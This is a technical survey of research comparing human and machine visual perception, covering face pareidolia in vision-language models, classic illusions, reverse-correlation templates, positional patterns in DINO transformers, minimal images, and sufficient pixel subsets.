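With definitions, the smaller CLIP labelled 86% of the shuffled regions "human", compared with 71% of photographs of real faces. It put hardly any shuffled regions in the fifth category, "none of the above", probably because that phrase does not describe anything a picture could resemble. Chen and colleagues then gave every category four descriptions, using concrete ones for the fifth, such as "household objects without a face". The smaller CLIP now labelled 36% of the intact regions "human", 22% of the shuffled ones and none of the blank ones. Selectivity became positive against every control for both sizes of CLIP.

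Testing only on real faces would have led to a bad choice of wording for the fifth category. With "not a face", the smaller CLIP labelled 97% of the real faces correctly, far more than with either of the other two wordings, but it also labelled 86% of the blank patches "human".

Shuffling also creates new edges where the tiles meet. To check whether these edges mattered for CLIP, Chen and colleagues used blurred regions and phase-scrambled ones, in which the waves that make up the image keep their strength but move to random positions. Neither kind has tile edges, yet with definitions both CLIP models still labelled 84% to 98% of them "human", so the effect doesn't require the edges. However, drawing a grid of lines over the intact regions raised the smaller CLIP's rate from 19% to 72%, so edges can affect the answer. The researchers ran these extra controls only on CLIP, so part of LLaVA-1.5's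 34-point drop after shuffling could come from the edges rather than the lost arrangement.

### How the controls changed the conclusions

An earlier version of the paper, *When Visual Evidence is Ambiguous*, had no such controls and drew stronger conclusions. It reported that LLaVA-1.5 labelled 73% of non-human illusory faces "human", and that CLIP made the same mistake less often. It called this "semantic overactivation", meaning that training on text gives a model a strong concept of a human face that weak evidence can trigger. The November 2026 revision, *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, contains the data described above.

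If weak evidence overactivates the concept "human", a model should answer "human" more often when that evidence is present than when it is missing. LLaVA-1.5 does so when given definitions, but both sizes of CLIP, given the same definitions, answered "human" much more often for shuffled regions than for unshuffled ones. The 73% figure also seems less informative about LLaVA-1.5, because the model's rate can range from 11% to 96% depending on the question.

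In the new results, rewording changes the ranking of the model families, whereas the earlier version had held that it changes only the strength of the bias. LLaVA-1.5 ranks above both sizes of CLIP when the wording uses definitions and below both when it uses bare names. SmolVLM is also a vision-language model but gives about as few "human" answers as the classifier without language, so language training alone does not produce high rates. The results also don't support the claim that a larger CLIP softens the bias, since the larger model gave more "human" answers than the smaller one under three of the four wordings and about as many under the fourth.

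LLaVA-1.5 answered with a single word, which the analysis converted into near-certainty, so its apparent confidence came largely from the format of its answer. This weakens another early finding, that a model's confidence does not indicate how biased it is, because the main example was LLaVA-1.5, which seemed both very confident and very biased. The result that holds up best is that face detectors seldom respond to illusory faces, even when they receive the exact region.

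The revised experiment also has limits. It used small, open models, the newest from 2024, and showed them cropped regions without the rest of the photograph, whereas a person normally sees the whole scene. Faces may also be a special case. *Diamonds in the Sky* (Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses, 2026), a study of the animals people see in clouds, notes that strong features make faces easier to detect, while animal shapes in clouds are more variable and ambiguous.

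### Newer models and famous illusions

For newer vision-language models, the best controlled evidence concerns classic illusions, such as two equal lines that look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The same difficulty is greater here, because a model may have read thousands of explanations of a famous figure and can then report what people see in it without responding to the picture as they do.

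Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, reversed the usual test by using pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain none, such as an ordinary duck in place of the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, or two lines that are actually unequal. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro treated most of these pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began with "In the following visual illusion". They also reported illusions in some of the simplified drawings that Ullman had meant as easy controls. *IllusionBench+* (2025) contains similar "trap" pictures. One shows two arcs of different sizes, and a model attributed the difference to the Jastrow illusion, in which equal arcs look unequal.

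Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, measured how much the familiar figure contributes to a model's answer. They altered illusions so that the correct answer reversed, and made matched pictures without the elements that cause the illusion. A model had to answer two opposite questions correctly about each picture ("Are they the same?" and "Are they different?"). GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones. On the altered illusions it mostly gave the answer for the famous version, which is why it scored well below the 25% expected from random answers.

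On the matched pictures without the illusion, GPT-5 also dropped, from 96.6% to 52.2%. About half of its fall thus occurred without any famous figure to remember, presumably because it often missed the difference or favoured the answer "same". Sun and colleagues divide the first drop by the second,

$$R = \frac{91.7 - 4.5}{96.6 - 52.2} \approx 2,$$

and interpret a value above 1 as a sign that memory overrides the picture. The Qwen models scored below 1, which Sun and colleagues attribute to weak visual processing. The same wrong answer can therefore have different causes in different models.

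The most thorough test uses models from late 2026. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, redrew 25 illusions, each in a normal version, a reversed version and a control without the elements that cause the illusion. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered questions about them in eight wordings, ranging from one that gave a false hint to one that gave the true answer.

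For questions such as "Which line looks longer?", Watanabe counted only the answers that named a side and computed

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{ill}}}{n_{\text{ill}} + n_{\text{other}}},$$

the share that named the side predicted by the illusion. Reversing the figure moves the illusion to the other side, so a model that always says "top" gets 0.5. For yes-or-no questions, he subtracted the rate on the controls, as Chen and colleagues do.

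When allowed to reason first, Sonnet named the illusion's side in 85% of the answers that picked a side, even after Watanabe told it that the two sides were equal. Reversing the figure also reversed the answers, so a preference for one side cannot explain this. When asked which line *is* longer, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time. Similarly, people keep seeing an illusion they know is false. But Watanabe notes that the models may just have learned how people describe the way such figures look, and that his data cannot distinguish between the two possibilities.

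Several figures failed the control test. The Kanizsa triangle is an illusory triangle suggested by notched discs. When the notches are turned outwards, people no longer see a triangle, but the models still reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of their answers, and Sonnet did so more often than for the real illusion. Both models also reported movement in the controls for several motion illusions, including the "rotating snakes". Results for this illusion show that a model can recognise a figure and still respond to its details. Both models said that the control was rotating, but when Sonnet reasoned first about the real illusion, 99% of its side answers named the direction predicted by the pattern of light and dark. Haiku chose the same direction whatever the pattern.

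### Answers from prior knowledge

Qwen2-VL, a small model, invented a person, but leading models also describe things they haven't been shown. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models about pictures they had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing picture more than 60% of the time. On six standard tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when the researchers removed the pictures. An empty input is therefore a useful control even for a strong model, because it shows how much of the score comes from the questions alone.

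Models also rely on expectations even when they are given the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on altered images of familiar subjects, such as a chicken with a third leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models answered every question about the unedited subjects correctly, but averaged only 17% on the altered images. About 76% of their answers matched the usual fact instead of the picture. *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) found a smaller drop across 16 models, from an average accuracy of 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on altered ones. People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, so the changes were easy to see.

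In some other tests, models do base their answers on the relevant part of a picture. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) used pictures in which one object contradicts expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Blurring that object made all eleven open models tested less inclined to give the answer supported by the picture, such as "eagle", while turning an equally large area elsewhere grey made almost no difference. The paper also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon with either a crop of the object or a random crop of the same size. These models gave the answer supported by the picture 83% to 91% of the time with the object and 30% to 51% with the random crop. This is the same comparison as between a face-like region and its background.

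However, cropping can itself change the answer. Of the nine open models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested this way, seven were reliably less likely to answer correctly when shown only the object than when shown the whole picture. When Vo and colleagues masked the backgrounds of their altered images, though, accuracy rose by 21 points. Surroundings may help a model identify an unexpected object, but they may also prompt it to give the usual number of legs from memory. The rates that Chen and colleagues measured on cropped faces may therefore not hold for the same faces in whole photographs.

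## Templates recovered from noise

Unlike the tests described so far, reverse correlation does not require a guess about what might affect the answer, such as the arrangement of a face's parts. A researcher shows an observer thousands of images of white noise, in which every pixel has a random brightness independent of its neighbours, and asks the same yes-or-no question about each one. Some images happen to resemble the observer's template slightly more than others, and those tend to get a "yes". Averaging the "yes" images cancels most of the randomness but keeps what they have in common. Subtracting the average of the "no" images gives the classification image, an estimate of the template.

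### From faint tones to absent letters

The method comes from research on hearing. In 1965, as a graduate student, Ahumada taped the noise from an experiment in which people listened for a faint tone, and looked for properties of the noise that correlated with their answers (Ahumada, 2001, *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*). In 1996 he published a visual version with himself as the observer. In 1,600 trials, he judged whether two lines laid end to end were level or the right one was a pixel higher. The left line never moved, so a perfect observer would have ignored it. The averaged noise showed that Ahumada had used both lines, presumably because he was unsure of their exact position and had to compare them.

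Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, asked people to find a letter S in white noise that never contained one. In experiments of this kind, the researcher tells participants that half of the images contain the target (*Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework*). According to Roop, Parrell and Lammert (2023), in *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation*, each participant judged 20,000 images, and each person's averaged noise showed an S. In a second experiment, people looked for a smile, and the same analysis produced an image of one. The noise in that experiment lay over faces without mouths, so the participants knew where a smile should be (*Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception*).

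The researchers had told people to look for an S, so one was bound to appear if the method worked. The informative result is the S's size, thickness and position in the image. What surrounds the noise also matters. *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception* describes a later experiment in which people looked for faces in noise inside an oval outline. Simple arrangements resembling eyes, nose and mouth triggered their reports, but outer features such as ears did not.

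People may also say "yes" without relying on the noise. Laflamme and Enns (2019), in *Superstitious Perception*, asked some participants to search the noise actively and others to look passively and let the target come to them. When passive observers reported a target, the noise tended to resemble it. Active searchers' reports showed no such relationship, and a convolutional network doing the same task behaved more like the passive group. If the answers do not depend on the noise, averaging cannot recover a template, however vividly the observer imagines the target.

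### Why averaging works

Suppose that an image has $m$ pixels and that the noise $n = (n_1, \dots, n_m)$ gives each of them an independent value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The observer's template is a list of weights $w = (w_1, \dots, w_m)$, scaled so that the squares add up to 1. The observer multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the results, and says "yes" if the total is positive:

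$$w \cdot n = \sum_i w_i n_i > 0 .$$

Call this total $z$. Any noise image is the sum of a part that lies along the template and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it,

$$n = z\,w + r .$$

The answer depends only on $z$. For noise of this kind $r$ is independent of $z$, so it averages to zero among the "yes" images and among the "no" images. What survives is the average of $z$, which is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ when $z$ is positive and $-0.80$ when it is negative. Therefore

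$$\bar n_{\text{yes}} - \bar n_{\text{no}} = 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; w \approx 1.6\,w .$$

In a two-pixel example, the observer's template is $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. The noise image $(1, -0.5)$ gives $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so the observer says "yes", while $(1, -1)$ gives $-0.2$, so the answer is "no". Over many trials, the average "yes" image minus the average "no" image approaches $(0.96, 1.28)$. Dividing this by its length, 1.6, recovers the template $(0.6, 0.8)$.

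Ahumada proved a more general version. If a cautious observer says "yes" only when $z$ exceeds some threshold, the multiplier 1.6 changes but the direction of the result does not. The direction also stays the same if the threshold varies from trial to trial. If it varies around zero with variance $\gamma^2$, the result shrinks by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}$. With $\gamma = 1$, the two-pixel example gives about $(0.68, 0.90)$, which still points in the right direction.

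The same algebra explains why the method takes so many trials. After $N$ trials split evenly between "yes" and "no", each pixel of the difference has a random error of about $2/\sqrt{N}$. A template spread evenly over 2,500 pixels has weights of 0.02, so the expected value at each pixel is 0.032. After 20,000 trials the error is 0.014, so even a perfectly consistent observer's template would barely show through. Researchers therefore often blur the result, as Gosselin and Schyns did. Roop and colleagues point out that blurring assumes in advance that the template has no fine detail. Their own approach needs fewer trials, but it assumes instead that the template consists of a small number of simple waves.

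### Observers without a single template

The proof assumes that the observer adds up weighted pixels. Suppose instead that the observer accepts an S whether it is light on dark or dark on light, and says "yes" whenever $|w \cdot n|$ is large. Reversing the sign of every pixel in a noise image gives an equally likely image that gets the same answer. These pairs cancel, so the "yes" and "no" images both have an expected average of zero. The expected classification image is therefore blank however many trials are run, even though the observer's answers depend only on its template $w$.

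The data still contain the information, but in the spread of the noise instead of its average. If this observer says "yes" half the time, the variance of $z$ is about 1.86 among the "yes" images and 0.14 among the "no" images. The variance stays at 1 in every direction perpendicular to $w$. Comparing the two spreads recovers $w$, though not its sign. Neuroscientists call the corresponding method for nerve cells spike-triggered covariance.

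Less extreme departures blur the result. An observer who accepts an S in several positions produces an average of overlapping S's. Ahumada suspected something like this in his own data because the lines in his classification image were blurrier than the eye's optics would make them.

When some trials contain a real target, researchers can also detect the problem by comparing the template from those trials with the template from the rest. The two should match if the observer adds up weighted pixels. Ahumada's listeners failed this check. Their answers correlated with the energy in a narrow band of frequencies around the tone when it was present, and in a wider band when it was absent. Experiments on pure noise have no target trials to compare, but a researcher can still test whether the recovered template predicts answers to new images.

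### Human templates as classifiers

Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014), in *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, tested human templates by using them to sort photographs. White noise hardly ever looks like a car, so they generated the noise in a feature space, where a vision program describes each picture as a list of numbers. An algorithm turned 150,000 random lists into pictures, which have blobs and edges that white noise lacks. Online workers said whether each picture showed a given object. The researchers subtracted the average list for "no" from the average list for "yes" to get a template that they could apply directly to the lists describing real photographs.

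They compared this with a classifier trained on one photograph of the object and many photographs without it. The table gives average precision in percent.

| Object | Chance | Human template | One photograph | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 7.3 | 27.5 | 11.6 | 29.0 |
| person | 32.3 | 65.6 | 55.2 | 69.3 |
| fire hydrant | 0.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| bottle | 4.5 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| television | 2.6 | 23.8 | 38.6 | 43.1 |

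For cars, people and fire hydrants, the workers' answers to noise were more useful than a real example. This advantage disappeared with more real examples, and with five photographs of cars, the classifier reached 37.8% without the workers' answers. The template also depends partly on real pictures, because the feature space came from a network trained on ImageNet. But fire hydrants were not among that network's classes, and templates in an older, hand-designed feature space also beat chance for most objects.

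The fire hydrant template looks like a red hydrant with two arms, but when used as a classifier it often picked out people in red clothes. These mistakes suggest that much of its success came from colour, although a viewer would probably think the template had captured a hydrant's shape. Colour also varied with the workers' country: those in India imagined red sports balls, and those in the United States imagined orange or brown ones. Vondrick and colleagues attribute this difference to cricket in India and to basketball and American football in the United States.

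### Averages that look like digits

Researchers can show a network far more noise than a person would put up with. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) gave one million noise images to a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, then averaged the images it assigned to each digit. The network classified most of the noise as 8, but the averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as those digits and began to resemble them after about 10,000 images. The averages from logistic regression, a much simpler classifier that gives each class one weighted sum of the pixels, did not look like digits. Borji and Lin suggested from this difference that convolutional networks may extract features as human vision does.

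They then used the averages as templates, assigning each test digit to the average it matched best. The network's digit-like averages classified 25.8% of the test digits correctly, and the shapeless ones from logistic regression classified 47.6%, compared with 10% for guessing.

These figures measure how often the templates find the correct digit, not how often they predict the output of the classifier they came from, but the two can differ by no more than the classifier's error rate. The network misclassified 0.8% of the test digits, so its averages agreed with it on at most 26.6% of them. Logistic regression was right 92.5% of the time, so its averages agreed with it on at least 40%. The logistic regression averages therefore predicted their classifier better than the network's did, even though they meant nothing to a person.

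This is to be expected from the algebra. Logistic regression adds up weighted pixels, so its averages are mixtures of its ten sets of weights, and they look shapeless because the weights do. The convolutional network follows a more complicated rule, which a single template only roughly approximates. A template made from noise also describes how the network behaves around noise, and the network may behave quite differently around actual digits.

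On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the averages looked like nothing recognisable but classified 23.7% of the test pictures correctly, nearly as many as the digit-like averages did on digits. Laflamme and Enns found that rounding their network's weights to four decimal places made its classification images visibly worse but did not affect their other analyses. How much an average looks like its target to a person is therefore a poor measure of how well it predicts an observer's answers, which is what matters.

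The method nearly failed on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Borji and Lin used noise made of soft-edged stripes, which resembles photographs slightly more than white noise does. Averages from the best of seven networks classified 0.18% of the test images correctly, or about 90 out of 50,000, compared with 50 for guessing. That network assigned none of the million noise images to 564 of the classes. Two of the other networks put all million into a single class, which leaves no second group to subtract. The noise images were also only 32 pixels wide, while the networks had learned from images 224 pixels wide, so this was not the most favorable test of the method.

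Borji and Lin had one clear success in finding a learned concept. They put a small cross in the corner of half the zeros in a training set and relabelled those zeros "1". The trained network classified normal digits almost perfectly, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem, but it classified every zero with a cross as a 1. Its noise averages showed a strong spot exactly where the cross had been. The method suits this kind of shortcut, which always appears in the same place and pushes the answer in the same direction.

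### Patterns inside vision transformers

Many current vision models do not answer questions about pictures, so there are no "yes" and "no" images to average. Lin and colleagues instead examined the internal activity that noise produces in vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and computes a list of numbers for each one, using information from the other patches. The models are self-supervised, meaning they learned from pictures without labels, and most of the work concerns DINO and its successors DINOv2 and DINOv3.

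The researchers gave each model a white-noise image of 448 by 448 pixels, which DINO and DINOv3 divide into a grid of 28 by 28 patches. From the last layer they took each patch's key, a list of numbers used to compute how much other patches draw on it. They then used a standard calculation to find the weighted sums of these numbers that varied most across patches. Each weighted sum gives every patch one value, so it can be drawn as a map on the grid. Since the pixels are independent and the patches do not overlap, nothing in the input would make neighbouring patches have similar values.

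To test for such similarity, the researchers used a statistic called Moran's $I$. If $c_a$ is the value of patch $a$, measured from the average of all patches, then

$$I = \frac{\text{average of } c_a c_b \text{ over pairs of adjacent patches}}{\text{average of } c_a^2 \text{ over all patches}} .$$

Without spatial structure, $I$ is close to 0. Suppose the left half of a 28-by-28 map is $+1$ and the right half is $-1$. Of its 1,512 adjacent pairs, only the 28 that straddle the middle disagree, so $I = (1484 - 28)/1512 \approx 0.96$. A direction counts as spatially coherent if $I$ is at least $3/\sqrt{N}$ above its chance value, where $N$ is the number of patches. On this grid the cut-off is about 0.11. The leading directions of the base-sized DINOv3 reached 0.96 to 1.00, and their maps show smooth waves across the whole image.

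A network could pass this test just by blending neighbouring patches, which would produce a different smooth pattern for every noise image. A second measure, the recurrence index $\kappa$, checks whether the pattern stays the same. The researchers recorded the responses $R_1, \dots, R_8$ to eight noise images, subtracting from each the average over its patches. They then multiplied the mean of the first four by the mean of the last four, number by number, added up the products, and divided by the average squared size of a single response:

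$$\kappa = \frac{\left\langle \tfrac14\sum_{i=1}^{4} R_i,\; \tfrac14\sum_{i=5}^{8} R_i \right\rangle}{\tfrac18\sum_{i=1}^{8} \lVert R_i\rVert^2} .$$

If each response is a fixed pattern $T$ plus a part that depends on the particular noise, the noise-dependent part cancels on average in the numerator, leaving only $\lVert T\rVert^2$. So $\kappa$ estimates the share of the response that stays the same regardless of the noise. It averaged 0.22 for DINO, 0.76 for DINOv2 and 0.95 for DINOv3.

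The coherent directions also account for much of the variance among patches in real photographs. In the base-sized DINOv2, they make up 8% of all directions but account for 53% of the variance. In DINOv3, they make up 2% and account for 65%. This affects object discovery, in which a program splits a picture into two groups of similar patches and draws a box around the group it classifies as the object. The score is the percentage of pictures in which the box overlaps a real object well enough.

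| Model (base size) | Unaltered | Coherent directions scaled down | Random directions scaled down |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 68.7 | – | – |
| DINOv2 | 47.7 | 65.4 | 39.9 |
| DINOv3 | 42.5 | 68.1 | 42.6 |

The newer models had scored far below the old one, although they do better on many tasks when a trained program uses their features. Scaling down the directions found with a single noise image raised their scores almost to the old model's, so their features already contained the information about objects. When the researchers ran object discovery with DINOv3 on 50 new noise images, it produced the same box every time, covering about half the picture.

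### The role of the training task

Lin and colleagues traced the difference to the loss function. DINO has only an image-level loss, which rewards the model for giving similar overall descriptions of different crops of the same picture. DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a patch-level loss, which trains the model to predict the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. Among 24 self-supervised models, $\kappa$ was between 0.48 and 0.96 for those with a patch-level loss and between 0.08 and 0.24 for those without. It was high in the middle layers of both groups, but fell towards the end of the network only in models without a patch-level loss.

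Published models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two small models that were identical except that only one used the patch-level loss. That model had a strongly recurrent pattern within 10 passes through the data, and the other never did. By the end of training, it was 5.6 points worse than the other at object discovery but 3.4 points better at a simple classification test, so the patch-level loss had not made its features worse in general. In a second experiment, removing the patch-level loss from the training of an existing model, iBOT, weakened the pattern. Each comparison involved only one pair of models, but together with the clean split among the 24 models, they are good evidence that the loss causes the pattern.

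### Whether this is pareidolia

Lin and colleagues chose the word "pareidolia" because a person's expectations can outweigh weak evidence, and a patch-level loss similarly trains a model to predict properties of hidden patches. The model's response to noise would then reveal what it has learned to predict. But unlike a smile that a person finds in noise, the waves do not depict anything, and nobody has shown that they represent an object or the model's prediction of a hidden patch.

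The recurrence suggests that the patterns are an effect of position. White noise has the same statistics everywhere in the image, so a pattern that returns for every noise image can depend only on where a patch lies. The models also produced coherent patterns for a uniform grey image, in which patches differ only in position. Earlier methods for removing positional information from such features helped object discovery less than scaling down the directions found with noise. Those methods probably missed part of the effect, which is still consistent with an effect of position.

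One of the paper's experiments also counts against the visual analogy. The researchers added DINOv3's pattern to DINO's features until it accounted for about the same share of the variance as in DINOv3, and object discovery fell to DINOv3's level. When they shuffled the pattern's values among the patches, which destroyed the waves, object discovery fell just as far. The harm came from the amount of variance the pattern added, not its shape. Shuffling the parts of an illusory face, by contrast, removes most of the illusion for people.

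A more basic difference between DINOv3 and the people who searched for an S is that the people's answers changed with the noise, which is why reverse correlation could recover their templates. 95% of DINOv3's response to noise stays the same from one image to the next. This makes it more like Qwen2-VL, which described a person whenever it received a blank patch, although nobody has been able to name any content in DINOv3's fixed response. "Positional bias" would be a more accurate term for that response than "pareidolia".

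## Minimal images and sufficient pixels

Researchers can start from a photograph that an observer recognises and remove parts until the observer no longer recognises it, whereas reverse correlation starts from noise.

### The smallest patch that people recognise

*Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (Ullman, Assif and colleagues, 2016) defines a minimal image as a patch that people reliably recognise, but no longer recognise after any cropping or blurring. (This is Shimon Ullman, not the Ullman who wrote *The Illusion-Illusion*.) The search began with ten greyscale photographs, each of a different kind of object. Every patch had five reduced versions: four crops from its corners, each 20% smaller, and one copy with 20% lower resolution. If at least half of the viewers recognised a patch, the researchers showed its reduced versions to other people. The patch was a minimal image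 if none of its reduced versions reached 50% recognition.

Ullman and colleagues showed each participant only one patch from each photograph, because someone who has just seen a whole eagle will recognise a scrap of its wing. They therefore needed about 14,000 people to test 3,553 patches.

Between a minimal image and the hardest of its reduced versions, the share of viewers who recognised the object dropped by 57 percentage points on average. A whole photograph contains so many overlapping cues that losing one makes little difference, but a minimal image has few to spare, so whatever the reduction removed must have mattered. Ullman and colleagues also infer from the steep drop that people rely on similar features, because the group's average would decline gradually if each person needed a different detail.

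Ullman and colleagues then tested the leading vision programs of the time, including a convolutional network, on the minimal images and their reduced versions. The recognition gap, which is the recognition rate for a minimal image minus the rate for its reduced version, was 0.71 for people and only 0.14 for the programs. They concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the programs lacked and that are "critical for recognition". Those programs are now outdated, but researchers still use this kind of comparison, and it has a flaw that applies to newer models too.

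### Letting the network choose the patches

People's answers had determined which patches counted as minimal, so a drop in human recognition was part of the definition. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) also note in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* that the average human gap of 0.71 covered only minimal images that more than 65% of people recognised and reduced versions that fewer than 20% recognised. The human gap therefore could not be below 0.45, whereas the programs' gap had no guaranteed minimum.

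Funke and colleagues ran the search for minimal images on a network instead of people. They chose BagNet-33, a convolutional network that can process patches as small as 33 pixels wide. Starting from a whole picture, they repeatedly kept the reduced version in which the network was most confident of the correct class, and stopped when no version reached 50%. On the photographs from the original study, confidence fell by an average of 0.99 between the last version that reached 50% and the best of its reduced versions. This measure is conservative because it uses the best reduced version rather than the worst. For a picture of glasses, confidence fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

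*Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix, 2019) had already shown the reverse of Ullman's result. The study tested every square region of a given size to find those where shifting the frame by one pixel, or shrinking it by two, switched a network's answer between right and wrong. It then showed people 40 pairs of regions that differed in this way for a network. The results look very different depending on whether patches are selected by human or network responses.

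| Patches chosen by | Gap for people | Gap for machines |
|---|---|---|
| people (Ullman and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| networks (Srivastava and colleagues) | 0.145 | 0.56 |
| a network (Funke and colleagues) | not tested | 0.99 |

Whichever observer chose the patches had the larger gap. By the 2016 study's reasoning, the second row would show that people lack features critical for recognition, a conclusion that Funke and colleagues rightly call overreaching. The sizes of the gaps are also hard to compare, because the figures for people are differences in the share of people who recognised a patch, while 0.99 is a difference in one network's confidence, and networks tend to give confidences near 0 or 1. BagNet-33 could be tested on nine of the original photographs and recognised only three of them well enough for the search to begin, although about 60% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures also qualified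 and gave a similarly large gap.

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020) provide independent support in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*. They trained 16 networks to classify small greyscale pictures from their single most informative patch, using a different patch size for each network. For 3,492 of 5,000 test pictures, confidence in the correct class fell by more than 0.5 between two neighbouring sizes. Each network had trained on patches of the size it was tested on, so the drops were not due to unfamiliarity with small patches. But each drop is measured between two separately trained networks, so some of it may come from chance differences in training.

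People and networks differ in which patches they need to recognise an object. Srivastava and colleagues compared the two on six of Ullman's photographs and found an average of 13.4 fragile regions per picture for networks and 5.3 for people. These regions overlapped by less than 6% in every picture. People's minimal images centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head, while the networks' fragile regions often contained mostly background. The difference in location is better evidence than the difference in number, because the search covered every position for networks but not for people.

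People's minimal images are small, but for ResNet, a standard convolutional network, nearly 2% of regions spanning 80% of the picture's width were fragile. Slight changes turned wrong answers into right ones about as often as the reverse. If shrinking a region mattered only because it removed needed evidence, it should mostly have made answers worse. Many of these regions probably lie near the boundary between two answers, where almost any change can change the answer.

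Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) also ran the search on convolutional networks, cutting each patch to 75% of its height and width at every step. They compared networks whose units covered image windows of different sizes, using images that included sketches, which have no texture. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* concludes that the features needed for reliable recognition span at most about 4% to 5% of the picture. The networks also learned how these features are arranged relative to one another, particularly for sketches, so a small minimal patch does not mean that a network ignores arrangement when given the whole picture.

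### Newer models and video

Later models are better at recognizing objects with missing parts. Kassaw and Luzi (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, found that vision transformers were only modestly less accurate than people on partly hidden objects. Fences and leaves in front of an object still greatly reduced accuracy, especially for convolutional networks.

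Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) extended the search to video in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*. They cropped 36 short kitchen videos, filmed from the cook's point of view, and asked 4,360 people to type what the cook was doing. For actions such as "close" and "pour", recognition typically fell by 30 to 45 percentage points between a minimal clip and its smaller versions. Playing five segments of a minimal clip in the wrong order brought recognition below 50% for 73% of the clips, so people often needed the order of events as well as the picture.

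The researchers tested Side4Video, a model that adds a small trainable network to a CLIP-type image encoder. As the clips shrank, its confidence declined more gradually and sometimes rose. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues found that people relied on a few details, such as a hand gripping an object, while the model relied more on surrounding objects.

This looks like the 2016 result with a better model, but people again chose the clips. To adjust the comparison, the researchers set a confidence threshold for each action so that the model "recognised" the same share of minimal clips as people did. In one example, people recognised 59% and the matching threshold was a confidence of 0.15. A clip just above that threshold can lose at most about 15 points, so a small gap is partly built into the measure. The model's reliance on surroundings is more interesting than its small gap, because that finding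 comes from examining what each crop removed. A fair comparison of the gaps would require running the search on the model.

### Sufficient pixel subsets

A crop keeps one solid piece of a picture, but a computer can also search for a scattered set of pixels. Let $x_S$ be the picture $x$ with every pixel outside the set $S$ masked, meaning replaced by a fixed colour, usually the average over the dataset. The set is sufficient for class $c$ if

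$$p_c(x_S) \ge \tau,$$

where $p_c$ is the network's confidence in the class and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.99. A sufficient pixel subset is a smallest set that meets this condition. Finding the very smallest is usually intractable, so researchers settle for a small set that a simple procedure can find.

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses backward selection. The program tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, permanently masks the one whose removal leaves the model's confidence highest, and repeats until every pixel is masked. It then restores pixels, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches the threshold.

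Suppose a picture of a ship has five pixels. Each unmasked pixel adds a fixed amount to the score $s$ for "ship": sky 3, bow 2, stern 2, water 0.5 and bird −1. The confidence is $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

| Pixel masked | Pixels left | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all five | 6.5 | 0.998 |
| bird | sky, bow, stern, water | 7.5 | 0.999 |
| water | sky, bow, stern | 7.0 | 0.999 |
| stern | sky, bow | 5.0 | 0.993 |
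| bow | sky | 3.0 | 0.953 |
| sky | none | 0.0 | 0.500 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the program restores the sky pixel, gets a confidence of 0.953 for "ship" and stops, so the sufficient subset is that single pixel.

Five pixels take 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 trials. A picture from CIFAR-10 has 1,024 pixels and takes about 525,000, and an ImageNet picture with 89,401 pixels would take about 4 billion. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore used the gradient. If $M$ is the mask, with 0 for a visible pixel and 1 for a masked one, then

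$$\nabla_M\, p_c\big(x \odot (1-M)\big)$$

estimates for all pixels at once how the confidence would change if each became slightly more masked ($\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel). The program masks the 100 pixels whose loss should do least harm, recalculates, and finishes in about 900 steps. The estimate holds only for small changes, so the resulting set may be larger than necessary. It is still sufficient, because the program checks the final confidence on the network itself.

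### Confidence from 5% of the pixels

On CIFAR-10, three convolutional networks needed on average only 2.2% to 2.5% of a picture's pixels, or about 25 pixels, to stay at least 99% confident. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation: a network finds strong evidence for a class where people see nothing meaningful. Unlike synthetic images that networks accept with high confidence, these subsets consist of unaltered pixels from real photographs. Correcting the networks' tendency to be overconfident raised the average only to 2.9% and 3.5% for two of them. (The third was then almost never 99% confident.)

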